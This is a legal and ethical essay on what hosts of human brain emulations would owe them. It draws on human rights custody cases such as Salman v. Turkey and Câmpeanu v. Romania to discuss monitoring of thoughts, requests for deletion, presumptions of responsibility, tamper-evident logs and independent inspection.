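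If one emulation threatens to attack another in twelve subjective hours, and both run at a speed factor of 1,000, the host has about 43 seconds to respond. Staff who learned of the threat could not intervene in time unless software automatically slowed both emulations. For fast emulations, then, much of the operational duty becomes a systemic duty to have such software ready.

### What a host ought to know

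A prison learns that a detainee is suicidal from what he says and does. A host could in principle record every state of an emulation's brain model, including thoughts the emulation never expresses. If a host "ought to have known" everything it could have found out, that would include nearly every plan and despairing thought, and its safest legal course would be to read every mind continuously. If the host may instead choose not to look, it might avoid liability by staying ignorant.

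The earliest hosts could fairly call it a disproportionate burden to monitor neural activity for plans to hurt somebody. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. If each fired once a second and the host used five bytes to log each firing, it would record about 430 gigabytes for every subjective second, or 37 petabytes for every subjective day. The host would also have to interpret the data, because a plan to hurt somebody is not obvious from a recording of neurons firing. But software that analysed the activity as it happened and kept only its alerts would need far less storage, so the excuse would weaken as the science improved.

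*Osman* offers a more durable answer. The court did not blame the police for missing what a search of Paget-Lewis's home might have revealed, because the police reasonably thought they had no grounds to search it. What authorities ought to know therefore depends partly on where they are entitled to look. If the law forbade hosts to read thoughts without good reason, a host would not breach its duty by missing something that only a forbidden reading would have shown. It would still be responsible for ignoring access records, complaints, hardware faults and the emulation's behaviour.

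Most of the evidence in the custody cases was of this ordinary kind, and the prisons could have gathered it without access to a prisoner's thoughts. Staff at Exeter found a noose. Renolde had cut his arms, described his hallucinations and written a letter about ending his life. A nurse could also have checked whether he swallowed his medicine. People who knew Linford's history could have passed it on.

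Protecting mental privacy might still mean that some people die whom a scan could have saved. A friend and a prison officer both thought Keenan seemed in good spirits on the day he died, and a scan might have shown otherwise. But even accurate scans would mostly flag people who were in no danger. If ten emulations out of 10,000 are planning to harm themselves, a detector that identifies nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 109 emulations, about 100 of them wrongly. If the host responds to each alarm with restrictions, it will restrict about eleven emulations that were not in danger for every one it helps. *Younger v The United Kingdom*, a summary of a 2003 decision, notes that prisons need not regard every prisoner as a potential suicide.

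The emulation may also need protection from its host. A prisoner can plan a complaint or decide to mistrust his guards without their knowing, but a host that reads an emulation's thoughts would discover both. A malicious engineer with the same access would also learn what frightens the emulation. Continuous monitoring might therefore protect it from outsiders but put it at greater risk from staff.

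Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to inspect private computers without leaking what is on them. A digital inspector would have full access, report only whether it had found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Anyone could check its source code. They also think regulators may need to police harm entirely within an AI's thoughts, because an advanced AI could imagine other minds so vividly that they were conscious. There is no obvious reason to expect an ordinary human emulation to do this.

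Such an inspector would be useful for checking what a host does to its emulations. It would be much less attractive as a permanent reader of their thoughts because, even if nothing leaked, the emulations would know that something was always reading. The host might also alter the inspector or copy its memories before the inspector discarded them. If the inspector were itself a conscious digital mind, someone would have to consider what it was owed.

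The most defensible rule would let a host monitor machines, access and outward behaviour continuously, but read thoughts only with the emulation's consent or on specific evidence of serious danger. If the host relies on such evidence rather than consent, somebody independent should approve the reading and set its limits. An emulation with recurrent depression might well ask for an alarm that alerts a chosen doctor when its mood collapses, and it should be able to switch the alarm off while well. A host could also keep sealed recordings, opened only if harm occurs. These might help to prove what happened, but they would not warn anyone beforehand.

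### Requests for deletion

Protection is most intrusive when the person does not want it. In *Keenan*, the British government argued that requiring states to protect people from themselves would conflict with dignity and autonomy. The European Court replied that prisons can take general precautions without infringing autonomy, and that whether they may go further depends on the circumstances. The Court did not have to decide what duty a prison has to someone who wants to die after thinking about it clearly.

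In *Nevmerzhitsky v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may force-feed a detainee who consciously refuses food in order to save his life. The state must convincingly show that the feeding is medically necessary, follow procedural safeguards and avoid excessive force. The court found that Ukraine's treatment of the detainee was torture, because Ukraine had not shown that the feeding was necessary and staff had used handcuffs, a device to hold his mouth open and a rubber tube.

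In *Ciorap v. Moldova* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights reached the same conclusion about a prisoner whom staff had repeatedly force-fed with no medical evidence that his life or health was in serious danger. The Court found that their aim was to make him stop protesting.

These cases allow a custodian to override a competent person's choice to save his life, but they do not clearly require it. Under them, the custodian's purpose also matters. A host that refused to delete an emulation because it earned the host money could hardly claim to be protecting the emulation. Editing out the emulation's wish to die would be even more suspect if it had asked for deletion to protest its treatment, because the edit would also end the protest.

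Prisons have no equivalent to pausing, which seems gentler than force-feeding but leaves the emulation unable to protest or decide when it wakes. A short pause to arrange an independent assessment might be justified, particularly if the emulation is in pain. An indefinite pause would override its choice as completely as force-feeding overrode Nevmerzhitsky's.

A prisoner on hunger strike needs only to stop eating, but an emulation that wants to be deleted needs its host to act. The emulation runs only while its host supplies power and processing, so switching it off at its own request is closer to disconnecting a ventilator from a patient who has refused it, which many legal systems allow, than to assisting a suicide. Because it has to act, the host could still compare deletion to assisted suicide and cite *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), in which the European Court held that the right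 to life includes no right to die with somebody's help. Erasing the emulation's checkpoints goes further than disconnecting a ventilator, but the emulation has good reason to ask for it, since the host could otherwise restart it.

On balance, a host should be able to delay an emulation's request for deletion but not refuse it indefinitely. An independent assessor would need to check that the emulation understood the request, that no fault was distorting its judgment and that it was not trying to escape conditions the host could repair. If it wanted to die because it had been alone for a year, the host should first offer it company. The emulation should run at a speed factor close to 1 during the assessment, so that it does not wait subjective years for an answer.

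The request could cover the emulation's own checkpoints but not another copy that was already running. Two copies might both remember deciding to die, but one might since have changed its mind.

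## The presumption that the custodian is responsible for harm

A custodian's duties are hard to enforce when only the custodian knows what happened. Human rights courts therefore apply a *presumption of responsibility*, under which a custodian is held responsible for harm in custody unless it explains the harm convincingly. Emulations would need such a rule even more than prisoners do, because a host could keep all the records and also erase the victim's memory.

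### How the European rule developed

In March 1983, French police arrested Félix Tomasi in Corsica on suspicion of taking part in a terrorist attack that had killed one man and badly injured another. They questioned him for fourteen hours in all, three of them at night. Doctors who examined him over the next few days found injuries. France admitted that it could not explain them but denied that the police were to blame.

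In *Tomasi v. France* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that France had violated Article 3. Nobody had suggested that Tomasi's injuries predated his detention or were self-inflicted, so the court inferred that they came from his treatment in custody. It rejected France's argument that the injuries were slight, that Tomasi was young and healthy, and that circumstances in Corsica were unusual.

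Three years later, in *Ribitsch v. Austria* (1995), the state did offer an explanation. Ronald Ribitsch had come out of police custody in Vienna with a bruised arm, and an officer said Ribitsch had fallen against a car door. A criminal court convicted the officer, but an appeal court acquitted him. The European Court still found a violation. According to *Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, the World Organisation Against Torture's handbook for lawyers, the judges thought that even a real fall would explain the injuries only very incompletely. The acquittal reflected the high standard of proof in Austrian criminal trials and did not relieve Austria of responsibility. In *Selmouni v. France*, the European Court repeated the rule in what became its standard form: if someone enters police custody in good health and leaves it injured, the state must plausibly explain how.

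The court applied the rule to a death in *Salman v. Turkey* (2000). Agit Salman was a 45-year-old taxi driver in Adana with no history of illness. In the early hours of 28 April 1992, police took him from a taxi rank on suspicion of involvement with the PKK, an armed Kurdish organisation. No doctor examined him before officers put him in a cell. About 24 hours later, they brought him to a hospital, where a doctor judged that he had been dead for fifteen to twenty minutes.

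Turkey said that Salman had died of a heart attack. The autopsy found an enlarged heart and long-standing heart disease, and the country's leading forensic institute concluded that the stress of arrest could have caused his heart to fail. But Salman also had a broken breastbone beneath a large bruise, and photographs taken by his family showed bruising on the sole of his left foot. Turkey said the bone broke when officers tried to revive him with cardiac massage, but the officers did not mention a massage until four years after his death.

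Two foreign pathologists examined the evidence. Derek Pounder, of the University of Dundee, noted that the bruise lay directly over the fracture. The Turkish doctor had called the bruise old, but its purple colour was consistent with a fresh injury. Nobody performed the simple tissue test that would have shown which it was. Each lung weighed only 300 grams. When people die slowly of heart failure, their lungs fill with fluid and commonly weigh 500 to 600 grams each. The lower weight suggested a sudden death, whereas Turkey had described a long struggle for breath. Professor Cordner, of Monash University in Australia, thought the most likely explanation was that fear and pain from a beating had overstrained a diseased heart.

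The European Court held, by sixteen votes to one, that Turkey was responsible for Salman's death, and found unanimously that he had been tortured. Judge Greve, joined by Judge Bonello, agreed with the result but doubted whether the medical examination could support such detailed reasoning, since the doctor might have estimated the organs' weights by eye. Her opinion helps to show why the presumption is useful. Turkey had failed to account for Salman's injuries, so the court could hold it responsible even though nobody could reconstruct his last hours.

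The court normally requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but it accepts that strong inferences or unrebutted presumptions can supply this proof. When the authorities alone know most of what happened, an injury or death in custody raises a strong presumption against them, and they must give a "satisfactory and convincing explanation".

*Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015), in which police slapped two brothers, established that the presumption does not depend on a formal arrest. Police had brought one brother to the station to check his identity and were interviewing the other. Each brother saw a doctor on the day he was slapped and got a certificate describing marks on his face. The officers denied slapping them, but the Grand Chamber held that the presumption protects anyone who shows signs of ill-treatment after being under police control.

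The UN Human Rights Committee similarly presumes that an unnatural death in custody is an arbitrary killing by the state (General Comment 36, paragraph 29). Only a proper investigation showing that the state met its obligations can rebut this presumption.

The rule therefore has five steps:

1. The custodian had control of the person.
2. The person was in apparently sound condition when that control began.
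3. The person came to harm before it ended.
4. The custodian must explain the harm and support its explanation with evidence.
5. If the explanation does not convince the court, the custodian is responsible.

Courts often infer that a person entered custody in good health if there was no sign of illness. Nobody had examined Salman when he arrived, so the European Court relied on his apparent good health. A custodian that skips the entry examination has little reason to object to this inference, since the examination would have protected it by recording any earlier injury.

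### Detainees who disappear

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights follows the same steps and derives them from the state's position as guarantor. The Inter-American Court has extended the presumption to people who disappear.

Colombian police arrested Víctor Manuel Isaza Uribe, a trade unionist, in October 1987 in connection with a murder. Three weeks later, eight to ten armed men, some in military uniform, entered the prison and abducted him and three other detainees, according to *Isaza Uribe et al. v. Colombia*, a summary by the European Human Rights Advocacy Centre. After 31 years, the authorities had still not established what happened to him. Colombia suggested that paramilitaries or guerrillas might have taken him, that someone might have wanted revenge for the murder, or that he might have escaped with help.

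In 2018, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the presumption applies even more strongly to a disappearance than to an injury. Colombia had listed possibilities but had not explained what happened to the detainee. Even in the least serious of these, the guards had failed to protect him from the men who came for him. The court therefore found Colombia responsible for a forced disappearance without having to decide who the abductors were.

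In *Núñez Naranjo et al. v. Ecuador*, police arrested Fredy Núñez Naranjo on 15 July 2001, and a crowd of about 400 people then took him from the police station, according to the court's press release, *Ecuador Is Responsible for the Forced Disappearance of Fredy Núñez Naranjo* (2023). Ecuador pleaded force majeure, meaning that an unforeseeable and irresistible event had made the state's duty impossible to perform.

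The Inter-American Court of Human Rights replied that Ecuador had to prove this. It doubted that such a large crowd could have gathered and marched on the station unnoticed. Ecuador could not say how many people had got inside, whether they were armed or whether officers had tried to close the doors. The police accounts were very short and shared oddly identical phrases. Prosecutors did not inspect the station until more than nine months later. The police knew where the crowd had come from, only three kilometres away, but there was no evidence that they had tried to rescue him. The court added that a state cannot rely on a lack of evidence when it controls the means of obtaining it.

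By analogy, a host whose emulation vanished during a cyberattack would have to show how the hackers got in, which defences were running and what it did to recover the emulation. Proving the theft would rebut the suspicion that its own staff were to blame, but not the complaint that it had failed to protect the emulation. Under *Osman*, a court would then consider what the host knew or should have known about the danger. The Inter-American Court might be stricter, since in *Isaza Uribe* it described the state's responsibility for a detainee's safety as objective.

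### Limits of the presumption

The presumption establishes a state's liability without establishing any particular person's guilt. In a case about the alleged torture of a detainee named López, a government argued that it could not discuss the allegations until a criminal court gave its final verdict, because a ruling might prejudice the accused. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered that its purpose is to protect victims and repair harm, not to punish individuals.

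*Salman* shows why the two must remain separate. Prosecutors charged ten officers with homicide, including every custody officer on duty, but had no evidence of which of them had beaten him. A Turkish court acquitted them all. It would have been unjust to presume each officer guilty, since several may never have touched Salman, but it was not unjust to hold Turkey responsible for what happened in its police station. Similarly, a company might owe compensation to an emulation whose memories one of its engineers had altered, even if nobody could tell which one. But a court could not convict the engineer on duty merely because the company had lost its records.

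Some judges think courts have stretched the presumption too far. Samüt Karabulut suffered a head injury when Turkish police arrested him at a demonstration. Most of the European Court's judges did not accept his claim of a brutal and unprovoked attack, but still found a violation of Article 3 because Turkey had not convincingly explained the wound. Zagrebelsky and Sajó (2009) disagreed in *Case of Samüt Karabulut v. Turkey*. They pointed out that Karabulut had refused to disperse and had intervened when officers arrested another demonstrator. Turkish investigators and courts had already cleared the police, and the majority had found no fault with those proceedings. They wrote that reversing the burden of proof here demanded a *probatio diabolica*, a "devil's proof" that is practically impossible to provide.

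The two judges accepted the presumption for injuries in custody. So did Baka, Jungwiert and Butkevych in another partial dissent, in *Case of Balogh v. Hungary*. They thought it right to reverse the burden of proof when someone enters a police station healthy and leaves injured. The judges disagree about how far the rule should reach, and the objection in *Karabulut* suggests a sensible limit for hosts. It is fair to demand an explanation from a host that controls the machine and its records, but much less fair when the host is a data centre whose customer alone holds the passwords.

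The presumption also does not settle whether better care would have prevented the harm. Dudley Lee caught tuberculosis while awaiting trial for more than four years in Pollsmoor prison in Cape Town, which had neglected its precautions against the disease. A South African appeal court still rejected his claim for damages because he did not know who had infected him, so he could not prove that proper precautions would have kept that person away from him.

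In *Lee v. Minister for Correctional Services* (2012), South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled for Lee by five votes to four. Courts usually consider whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's negligence. The majority held that courts need not apply this test rigidly, and that it was enough that proper precautions would have reduced the risk to someone in Lee's situation. The minority thought Lee failed the existing test, and would have sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether the law should change.

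An emulation could easily face the problem Lee faced. If its host never checked for data corruption, one error among thousands might have damaged its memory, and nobody could say which one or whether a check would have caught it. On the majority's reasoning, the emulation would need to show only that proper checks would have reduced the risk. *Lee* was an ordinary suit for damages, so its approach to causation may be easier to apply to a private host than the presumption, which courts developed for states.

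### A checkpoint as the entry examination

A host could record an emulation's condition on arrival far more completely than any doctor can record a prisoner's, by saving a checkpoint before first running the emulation. A host with the only copy could later alter it, so an independent trustee should hold another. The trustee would compute a *hash* of the file, a short string of characters that in practice changes if even one bit of the file does, and would digitally sign and date it. Anyone with the file could later recompute the hash and confirm that the checkpoint was unaltered. The trustee would still have to keep the whole file, because nobody could reconstruct a lost checkpoint from its hash. The file should be encrypted, and someone else should hold the key so that the trustee cannot run the emulation.

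A checkpoint records the emulation's state but does not show whether that state is healthy. To find out, somebody has to talk to the emulation and test its senses, memory and mood. OMCT explains that a qualified doctor should examine detainees without police in the room and record their injuries, the detainees' account of the cause, and whether the two are consistent. In one Turkish case, a doctor certified that none of seventeen detainees had suffered any blows. X-rays taken a few days later showed that one of them, Akkoç, had a broken chin. A host would be doing something similar if it ran the same automatic health check on all its emulations and recorded "normal" for each. An independent examiner should test each emulation on a machine that the host cannot observe.

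The original checkpoint becomes less useful with time, because an emulation that learns and forgets as people do will soon differ from it in many places. OMCT advises former detainees to see a doctor as soon as they are released, because delay makes it harder to connect an injury with custody. For the same reason, the trustee should receive a new checkpoint at regular intervals and whenever the emulation changes hosts. If Monday's checkpoint is sound and Tuesday's is not, the host has to account only for the day between them.

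Investigators might also be able to replay that day if the software always produces the same result from the same inputs. They could restart the emulation from Monday's checkpoint, feed in everything it originally saw and heard, and compare the outcome with Tuesday's checkpoint. Any difference would indicate that somebody had interfered. But the replay would put a conscious emulation through any abuse again, so investigators should compare the stored files instead wherever they can.

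### Logs as the custody record

The custody records in *Salman* had gaps. The arresting officers said they apprehended the detainee at 1.30 a.m., but the custody officer did not register him until 3 a.m., and no record covers the time between. Nobody recorded when detainees left their cells, which made it easier for the police to deny that they had interrogated him. For an emulation running at a speed factor of 1,000, an unexplained gap of ninety minutes would last more than two subjective months.

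A host's log should therefore record every pause, change of speed and restored checkpoint, and every time somebody reads or alters the emulation's memory. Engineers can make the log *tamper-evident* by including in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the hash in the next one. A host with complete control could still recalculate every hash, so it should send the latest one to the trustee every few minutes. The trustee could then detect any later change to the entries up to that point.

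This does not prevent the host from leaving something out in the first place. A counter of the brain model's time steps would help, if it ran on equipment that the host's staff could not alter. If the counter showed that the emulation had lived through ten subjective hours and the log covered only four, the host would have to account for the missing six. The log would not need to include any of the emulation's thoughts.

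OMCT notes that the European Court may also shift the burden of proof when a government withholds relevant evidence. A host that refused to hand over its logs would be in much the same position. A host that lost its logs in a fire would be less suspect than one that hid them, but the emulation would be just as unable to prove what happened. The loss should therefore count as a failure to explain the harm, unless the host can explain it another way. It would be different if the host had sent complete copies to the trustee and the trustee had lost them.

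### An emulation with altered memories

Suppose a commercial host runs an emulation called Ruth. In May, her brother mentions the furious letter she sent the company in March about its prices. She remembers neither the letter nor being angry. The trustee compares her weekly checkpoints and finds that the memory was present on 7 April and gone by 14 April, and that almost nothing else was lost. (This assumes that scientists can by then identify a single memory in a brain model.) Only the host could alter Ruth's memory. Its logs for three days of that week are missing, and it says it does not know what happened.

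The host had control, and the memory was intact in the earlier checkpoint but gone from the later one. The host therefore has to explain the loss. Because it has not done so, it would be responsible under the presumption.

A simple calculation shows why the host's silence is evidence against it. For 1,000 cases like Ruth's, we assume a 30% chance, before hearing from the host, that it is at fault. We also assume that 95% of innocent hosts could give a convincing explanation, because they keep good records, and that 20% of culpable hosts could invent one. The last column shows the result if only half of the innocent hosts keep records good enough to explain themselves.

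| | 300 hosts at fault | 700 innocent hosts, 95% able to explain | 700 innocent hosts, 50% able to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convincing explanation** | 60 | 665 | 350 |
| **No convincing explanation** | 240 | 35 | 350 |

With good records, 275 hosts fail to explain and 240 of them are at fault, so the probability of fault rises from 30% to

240 ÷ (240 + 35) ≈ 87%.

With poor records it rises only to

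240 ÷ (240 + 350) ≈ 41%.

The percentages are invented, and courts do not calculate in this way. A probability of 87% would arguably not be proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the example shows that a host's silence is much stronger evidence against it when an innocent host would nearly always have an explanation. Zagrebelsky and Sajó's objection applies to the case in the last column. An innocent police force may well be unable to explain a single blow in a street scuffle, so its failure to do so proves little.

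The example also shows that if hosts commonly kept poor records, each could escape liability by pointing out that even innocent hosts often have no explanation. Lawmakers should therefore require good records from the start and hold a host responsible when it has none, even if its failure to explain the harm would not by itself make fault probable. This is partly a decision about who should lose when the cause of the harm is unknown, and the host, unlike Ruth, could have kept the logs.

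It matters as much that culpable hosts cannot easily fake their records. If 95% of them could also produce a convincing explanation, a host's silence would leave the probability of fault unchanged at 30%. Even detailed logs would therefore be of little use to Ruth if the host could edit them at will.

### Defects, faults and self-modification

A host may argue that an emulation was already damaged when it arrived. Bulgaria made this kind of argument in *Anguelova v. Bulgaria*, about a young man named Zabchekov who died after several hours at a police station. A forensic report had dated his fatal skull fracture to at least ten hours before his death, which was before he encountered the police. The European Court found the explanation implausible and held Bulgaria responsible. Dating a flaw in an emulation could be much easier than dating a fracture. If the signed entry checkpoint contains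 the same flaw, the presumption against the host should normally no longer apply, and whoever scanned the brain should have to explain the flaw instead.

If the host did the scanning, there is no earlier healthy emulation to compare with the damaged one. The donor's medical records could serve as the entry examination, and the presumption should hold unless they reveal the same problem or the scanning records account for it. Hidden weaknesses are harder to judge. An emulation might arrive with a slight instability that causes a breakdown a year later, much as Salman arrived with a diseased heart. The weakness does not excuse a host that triggered the breakdown by mistreating the emulation, but the presumption should weaken if engineers can show that the flaw would have caused a breakdown even under good care.

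The presumption should still apply when hardware fails, because the host chose the machines and only it can inspect them. Faults are also foreseeable, so a host could rarely claim force majeure. Bits in computer memory do occasionally flip by accident, but blaming this for what happened to Ruth would be as incomplete an explanation as the car door in *Ribitsch*. A stray error can corrupt a few values, but it is very unlikely to remove one quarrel and leave everything around it intact. A better explanation would include the machine's error reports, evidence that the host was running the usual checks, and a pattern of damage that fits the fault.

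An emulation with access to its own settings might have altered itself. Perhaps Ruth was tired of being angry and deleted the memory, along with her memory of deciding to delete it. A host that proves this has explained the loss, though it may still have breached its duty to protect her if it ignored signs that she was unwell. But a host could easily forge a request from Ruth, or obtain a real one by asking repeatedly and restoring a checkpoint after each refusal. The presumption should therefore hold unless Ruth confirmed the request to the trustee before the change, through a channel the host could not control. If only Ruth could edit her memory, the host had no control over it, and the presumption should not apply.

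### Erased harm, copies and shared control

An engineer could torment an emulation for six hours and then restore it from a checkpoint saved before he began. The emulation would have no injury to show a court, so the presumption in its usual form would not arise.

The disappearance cases offer a way around this. OMCT reports that the European Commission of Human Rights, which used to establish facts for the European Court, thought that requiring medical evidence or eyewitnesses when someone has vanished into secret detention would undermine the ban on ill-treatment. For an emulation, the missing six hours should themselves count as the harm that the host must explain, because the emulation lived through them and that part of its life is gone. The host might have a good explanation, supported by records, such as a crash that left the emulation in agony. If it doesn't, a court should hold it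 responsible for erasing the time. Proving that anyone tormented the emulation would take further evidence, such as a record of the engineer's commands.

Suppose a host runs two copies of an emulation from the same noon checkpoint, and by evening one of them can no longer recognise faces. The host cannot excuse the harm by pointing to the healthy copy, since each can suffer separately. The healthy copy strengthens the case against the host, because both began in the same condition. A scanning defect is therefore a less likely cause, and the host has to explain what it did differently to the damaged copy. If both lose the ability at about the same time, a shared flaw becomes more likely and the presumption should weaken. When different hosts run the two copies, only the host of the damaged one should have to explain the difference.

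Finally, several companies may share control of an emulation. One might own the data centre, another supply software updates, and a third carry out repairs, while a fourth has the emulation as its customer. In *Salman*, the finding against Turkey did not depend on which of the ten officers was to blame, because Turkey was responsible for them all. Separate companies could each point to the others, as Colombia pointed to paramilitaries and guerrillas, and leave the emulation with no one to hold responsible.

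The presumption should first fall on the company that took the emulation in, because it chose the other companies and can require them by contract to keep logs. The presumption should shift to another company if the logs show that only that company could have altered the emulation at the relevant time. If the logs do not single out one company, the company that took the emulation in should remain answerable to the emulation, however the law divides the cost among the companies.

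## Investigation, inspection and complaint

A presumption against the custodian is useful only if somebody learns of the harm and brings a case. A prisoner's family may do both, but an emulation started from a checkpoint in a private data centre may be unknown to anyone outside, and its host can delete it without leaving a body. Human rights law requires an investigation after a death in custody, provides for inspections of places of detention before anyone has complained, and sometimes lets an outsider sue on behalf of a person who cannot.

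### What an effective investigation requires

A state must properly investigate a death in custody even if nobody turns out to be to blame. Portugal breached this procedural obligation in the case of the patient who walked out of the hospital in Coimbra, although the hospital had not failed to protect him.

*The Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death (2016)* (2017), published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is the standard guide. It revises a manual that a Minnesota lawyers' group helped prepare in the 1980s. The Protocol is not a treaty, but international courts use it. It covers deaths in prisons, psychiatric hospitals and other places where the state has heightened control over people's lives. The duty to investigate begins as soon as the state knows or should know of a potentially unlawful death, even if no one complains. When a detainee dies, the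 custodian must report the death without delay to an independent authority.

Investigators must start looking into a death as soon as possible, though without rushing, and they must still investigate if they start late. They must preserve the evidence, including phone logs and digital records, and find the witnesses. They must establish when, where and how the person died, and distinguish between natural death, accident, suicide and homicide. They should also look beyond the person who did the harm to superiors who were complicit and to policies that made the death more likely. If they decide against an autopsy, they should give their reasons in writing, and a court should be able to review the decision.

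An independent investigator must not take orders from a suspect. OHCHR adds that he must not adjust his decisions to suit what he presumes somebody wants. He also needs the power to compel witnesses, for which the Protocol cites *Edwards*. In that case, the European Court held that the inquiry into Christopher Edwards's death at Chelmsford was inadequate because it could not compel witnesses and because it sat in private.

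A host's own engineers may be the only people who understand its brain models, but an investigator who relied on them would not be independent. An inspectorate would need its own engineers, who might be very hard to find in the early years. Delay could also do more harm than in a prison. If a fault has killed one emulation and others are running on the same software at a speed factor of 1,000, a day's delay exposes them to the fault for 2.7 subjective years.

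The equivalent of an autopsy could be very thorough. An investigator would copy the machine's memory before anyone restarted it, then compare the emulation's last state with a sound checkpoint held by a trustee. Running the last state to ask the emulation what happened would wake a person in the middle of whatever went wrong, so the investigator should do this only after engineers have repaired the fault. The emulation would then be a surviving victim who needs care before giving evidence.

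Investigation is impossible if the host has erased everything, so a host should have to keep an emulation's final state, encrypted and paused, until an independent authority releases it. If the emulation asked to be deleted, the delay should be short.

Under the Minnesota Protocol, relatives should have legal standing, receive regular updates on the investigation and be able to suggest further steps. Their representative may attend the autopsy, and the authorities should pay for a lawyer if the family could not otherwise take part effectively. For an emulation, the best-informed relative might be another copy, which shares its memories up to the moment the two diverged. The brain's donor might also count as a relative. But investigators can limit the role of relatives who are suspects, and a donor who had been renting the emulation out could be among them.

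### The death of Valentin Câmpeanu

Valentin Câmpeanu had no relatives to take part. His mother abandoned him at birth in 1985, and he grew up in Romanian institutions. He was Roma and HIV-positive and had a severe intellectual disability. When he turned eighteen, a county panel ended his place in the child-care system because he was not enrolled in education. He was not at the hearing, and nobody represented him. The state never appointed a guardian for him, although the law required it to.

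The panel assigned him to the Poiana Mare psychiatric hospital, which refused him because it could not treat people with HIV. Officials then wrote to one institution after another. A small care centre accepted him after the panel mentioned his HIV but not his disability. He arrived on 5 February 2004 in a tattered tracksuit, without shoes, underwear or HIV medicine, and weighed 45 kilograms. Two days later he attacked other patients and broke a window. On 13 February the centre sent him to Poiana Mare, which soon moved him to a department with no psychiatrists.

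Monitors from the Centre for Legal Resources, a Romanian human rights organisation, visited the hospital on 20 February. They reported that the patient was alone in a locked, unheated room, wearing only a pyjama top and without bedding. He could not eat or use the toilet without help, and staff refused to help him, allegedly because they feared catching HIV. His only food was glucose from a drip. The monitors asked for his immediate transfer to an infectious diseases hospital. The manager refused, considering him "a social case" rather than an emergency. The patient died that evening. The next day the Centre, unaware of his death, drafted urgent letters to officials about his condition.

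Romanian law required an autopsy, but the hospital did not perform one because it decided that the death of someone with his two conditions was not suspicious. Pathologists exhumed him eight months later and found that he had died of pneumonia, which neither institution had diagnosed. Prosecutors closed the case in 2005 and again in 2007. A district court ordered them to reopen it, but a higher court overruled that order in 2008. A commission of county officials had meanwhile concluded that "no human rights were breached".

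In *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Romania had failed to protect Câmpeanu's life, failed to investigate his death and offered people like him no effective remedy. Romania relied on a medical record showing that the hospital had given him HIV medicine. The Centre replied that the original record mentioned no such medicine and that the new version was in different handwriting. The judges did not decide whether anyone had forged the record, but they found Romania's account unconvincing.

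### Letting an outsider sue

The Strasbourg court normally hears only from victims, their chosen representatives or, after a death, close relatives, and the Centre was none of these. Its monitors had seen Câmpeanu once, when he was unable to instruct them. A year earlier the court had refused to hear an organisation in a case about fifteen children and young people who died in a Bulgarian care home, partly because it had not pursued the matter in the Bulgarian courts.

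This time the judges accepted the Centre as Câmpeanu's "de facto representative". He had been extremely vulnerable and had no known family. The Centre had spent four years pursuing the case in Romania, where the authorities had treated it as his representative without objecting. Above all, Romania had failed to appoint a guardian for him, and if nobody else could sue, that failure would have let it escape responsibility. The court recommended that Romania provide people in his position with independent representation.

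Judge Pinto de Albuquerque agreed with the result but not the reasoning. The majority had called the circumstances exceptional and then, to justify its recommendation, said that they revealed a wider problem. He objected to giving weight to the Romanian authorities' acceptance of the Centre, since accountability would then depend on bodies that might be to blame. He also thought it should not matter whether an organisation had ever seen the victim alive, because that depends on luck.

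His last objection is especially strong for emulations. Monitors found Câmpeanu because he was in a building they could walk into, but they might never find an emulation on an encrypted disk. The majority's emphasis on exceptional cases has, however, been less restrictive than he feared. According to ESCR-Net's *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania*, the court has since let an organisation represent a man who died in an ordinary prison.

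### Visits and reviews

The monitors who found Câmpeanu belonged to a private organisation. Europe also has an official inspectorate, the Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, which works under a 1987 treaty. It may visit any place where a public authority holds people. It notifies the government before a visit but can also go to places it did not name in the notice, and its members may talk to detainees in private. Its reports normally stay confidential until the government agrees to publish them.

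The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a 2002 UN treaty, created a similar international body and requires each member state to have its own inspectorate. National inspectors can return to a hospital within a week, while an international committee can visit the same hospital only every few years.

Courts also check on detention. Dutch authorities placed Frits Winterwerp in a psychiatric hospital in 1968, and courts renewed his detention year after year without hearing him. In *Winterwerp v. the Netherlands* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state may confine someone as mentally ill only if objective medical evidence shows a disorder serious enough to require it, and only while the disorder lasts. Because patients may recover, they must be able to have a court review their detention at reasonable intervals. The Court repeated in Câmpeanu's case that they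 must have a chance to be heard in person or through a representative. Mental illness can justify changing how patients exercise this right, but not removing its substance.

Like the grounds for holding a detainee or involuntary patient, a host's reason for confining an emulation can expire, when a repair is finished or an experiment ends. By analogy, a court should regularly review whether the reason still holds, and it should hear from the emulation as well as the host.

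### Evidence on monitoring

In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley tested whether such measures reduce torture. Researchers examined sixteen countries from 1984 to 2014. They recorded which preventive measures each country had in law and which it practised, and compared these with estimates of how much torture took place. The measures fell into four groups: safeguards during detention, prosecution of torturers, monitoring visits and complaints procedures.

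Safeguards during detention, such as telling the family and letting the detainee see a lawyer and a doctor, had the strongest association with less torture, followed by prosecution. Monitoring also helped, particularly when inspectors could arrive unannounced and interview detainees privately. Complaints procedures had no measurable effect, and good laws had little effect unless officials followed them.

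The study covers only sixteen countries, and its measures of torture are estimates because governments hide it. Better monitoring may bring more torture to light, which would make monitoring look less effective than it is. Countries that let inspectors in may also be reforming their police in other ways, which would make monitoring look more effective than it is. Because the study concerns torture by officials, it is weaker evidence about neglect in care homes and no evidence about brain emulations. Even with these limits, it is a good reason not to rely on a complaints form.

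Poiana Mare shows what can happen when inspectors report and nobody acts. The anti-torture committee visited the hospital in 1995, 1999 and 2004 and was very critical each time. Even so, 81 patients died there in suspicious circumstances in 2003 and another 28 in the first five months of 2004. The hospital had 436 patients in February 2004.

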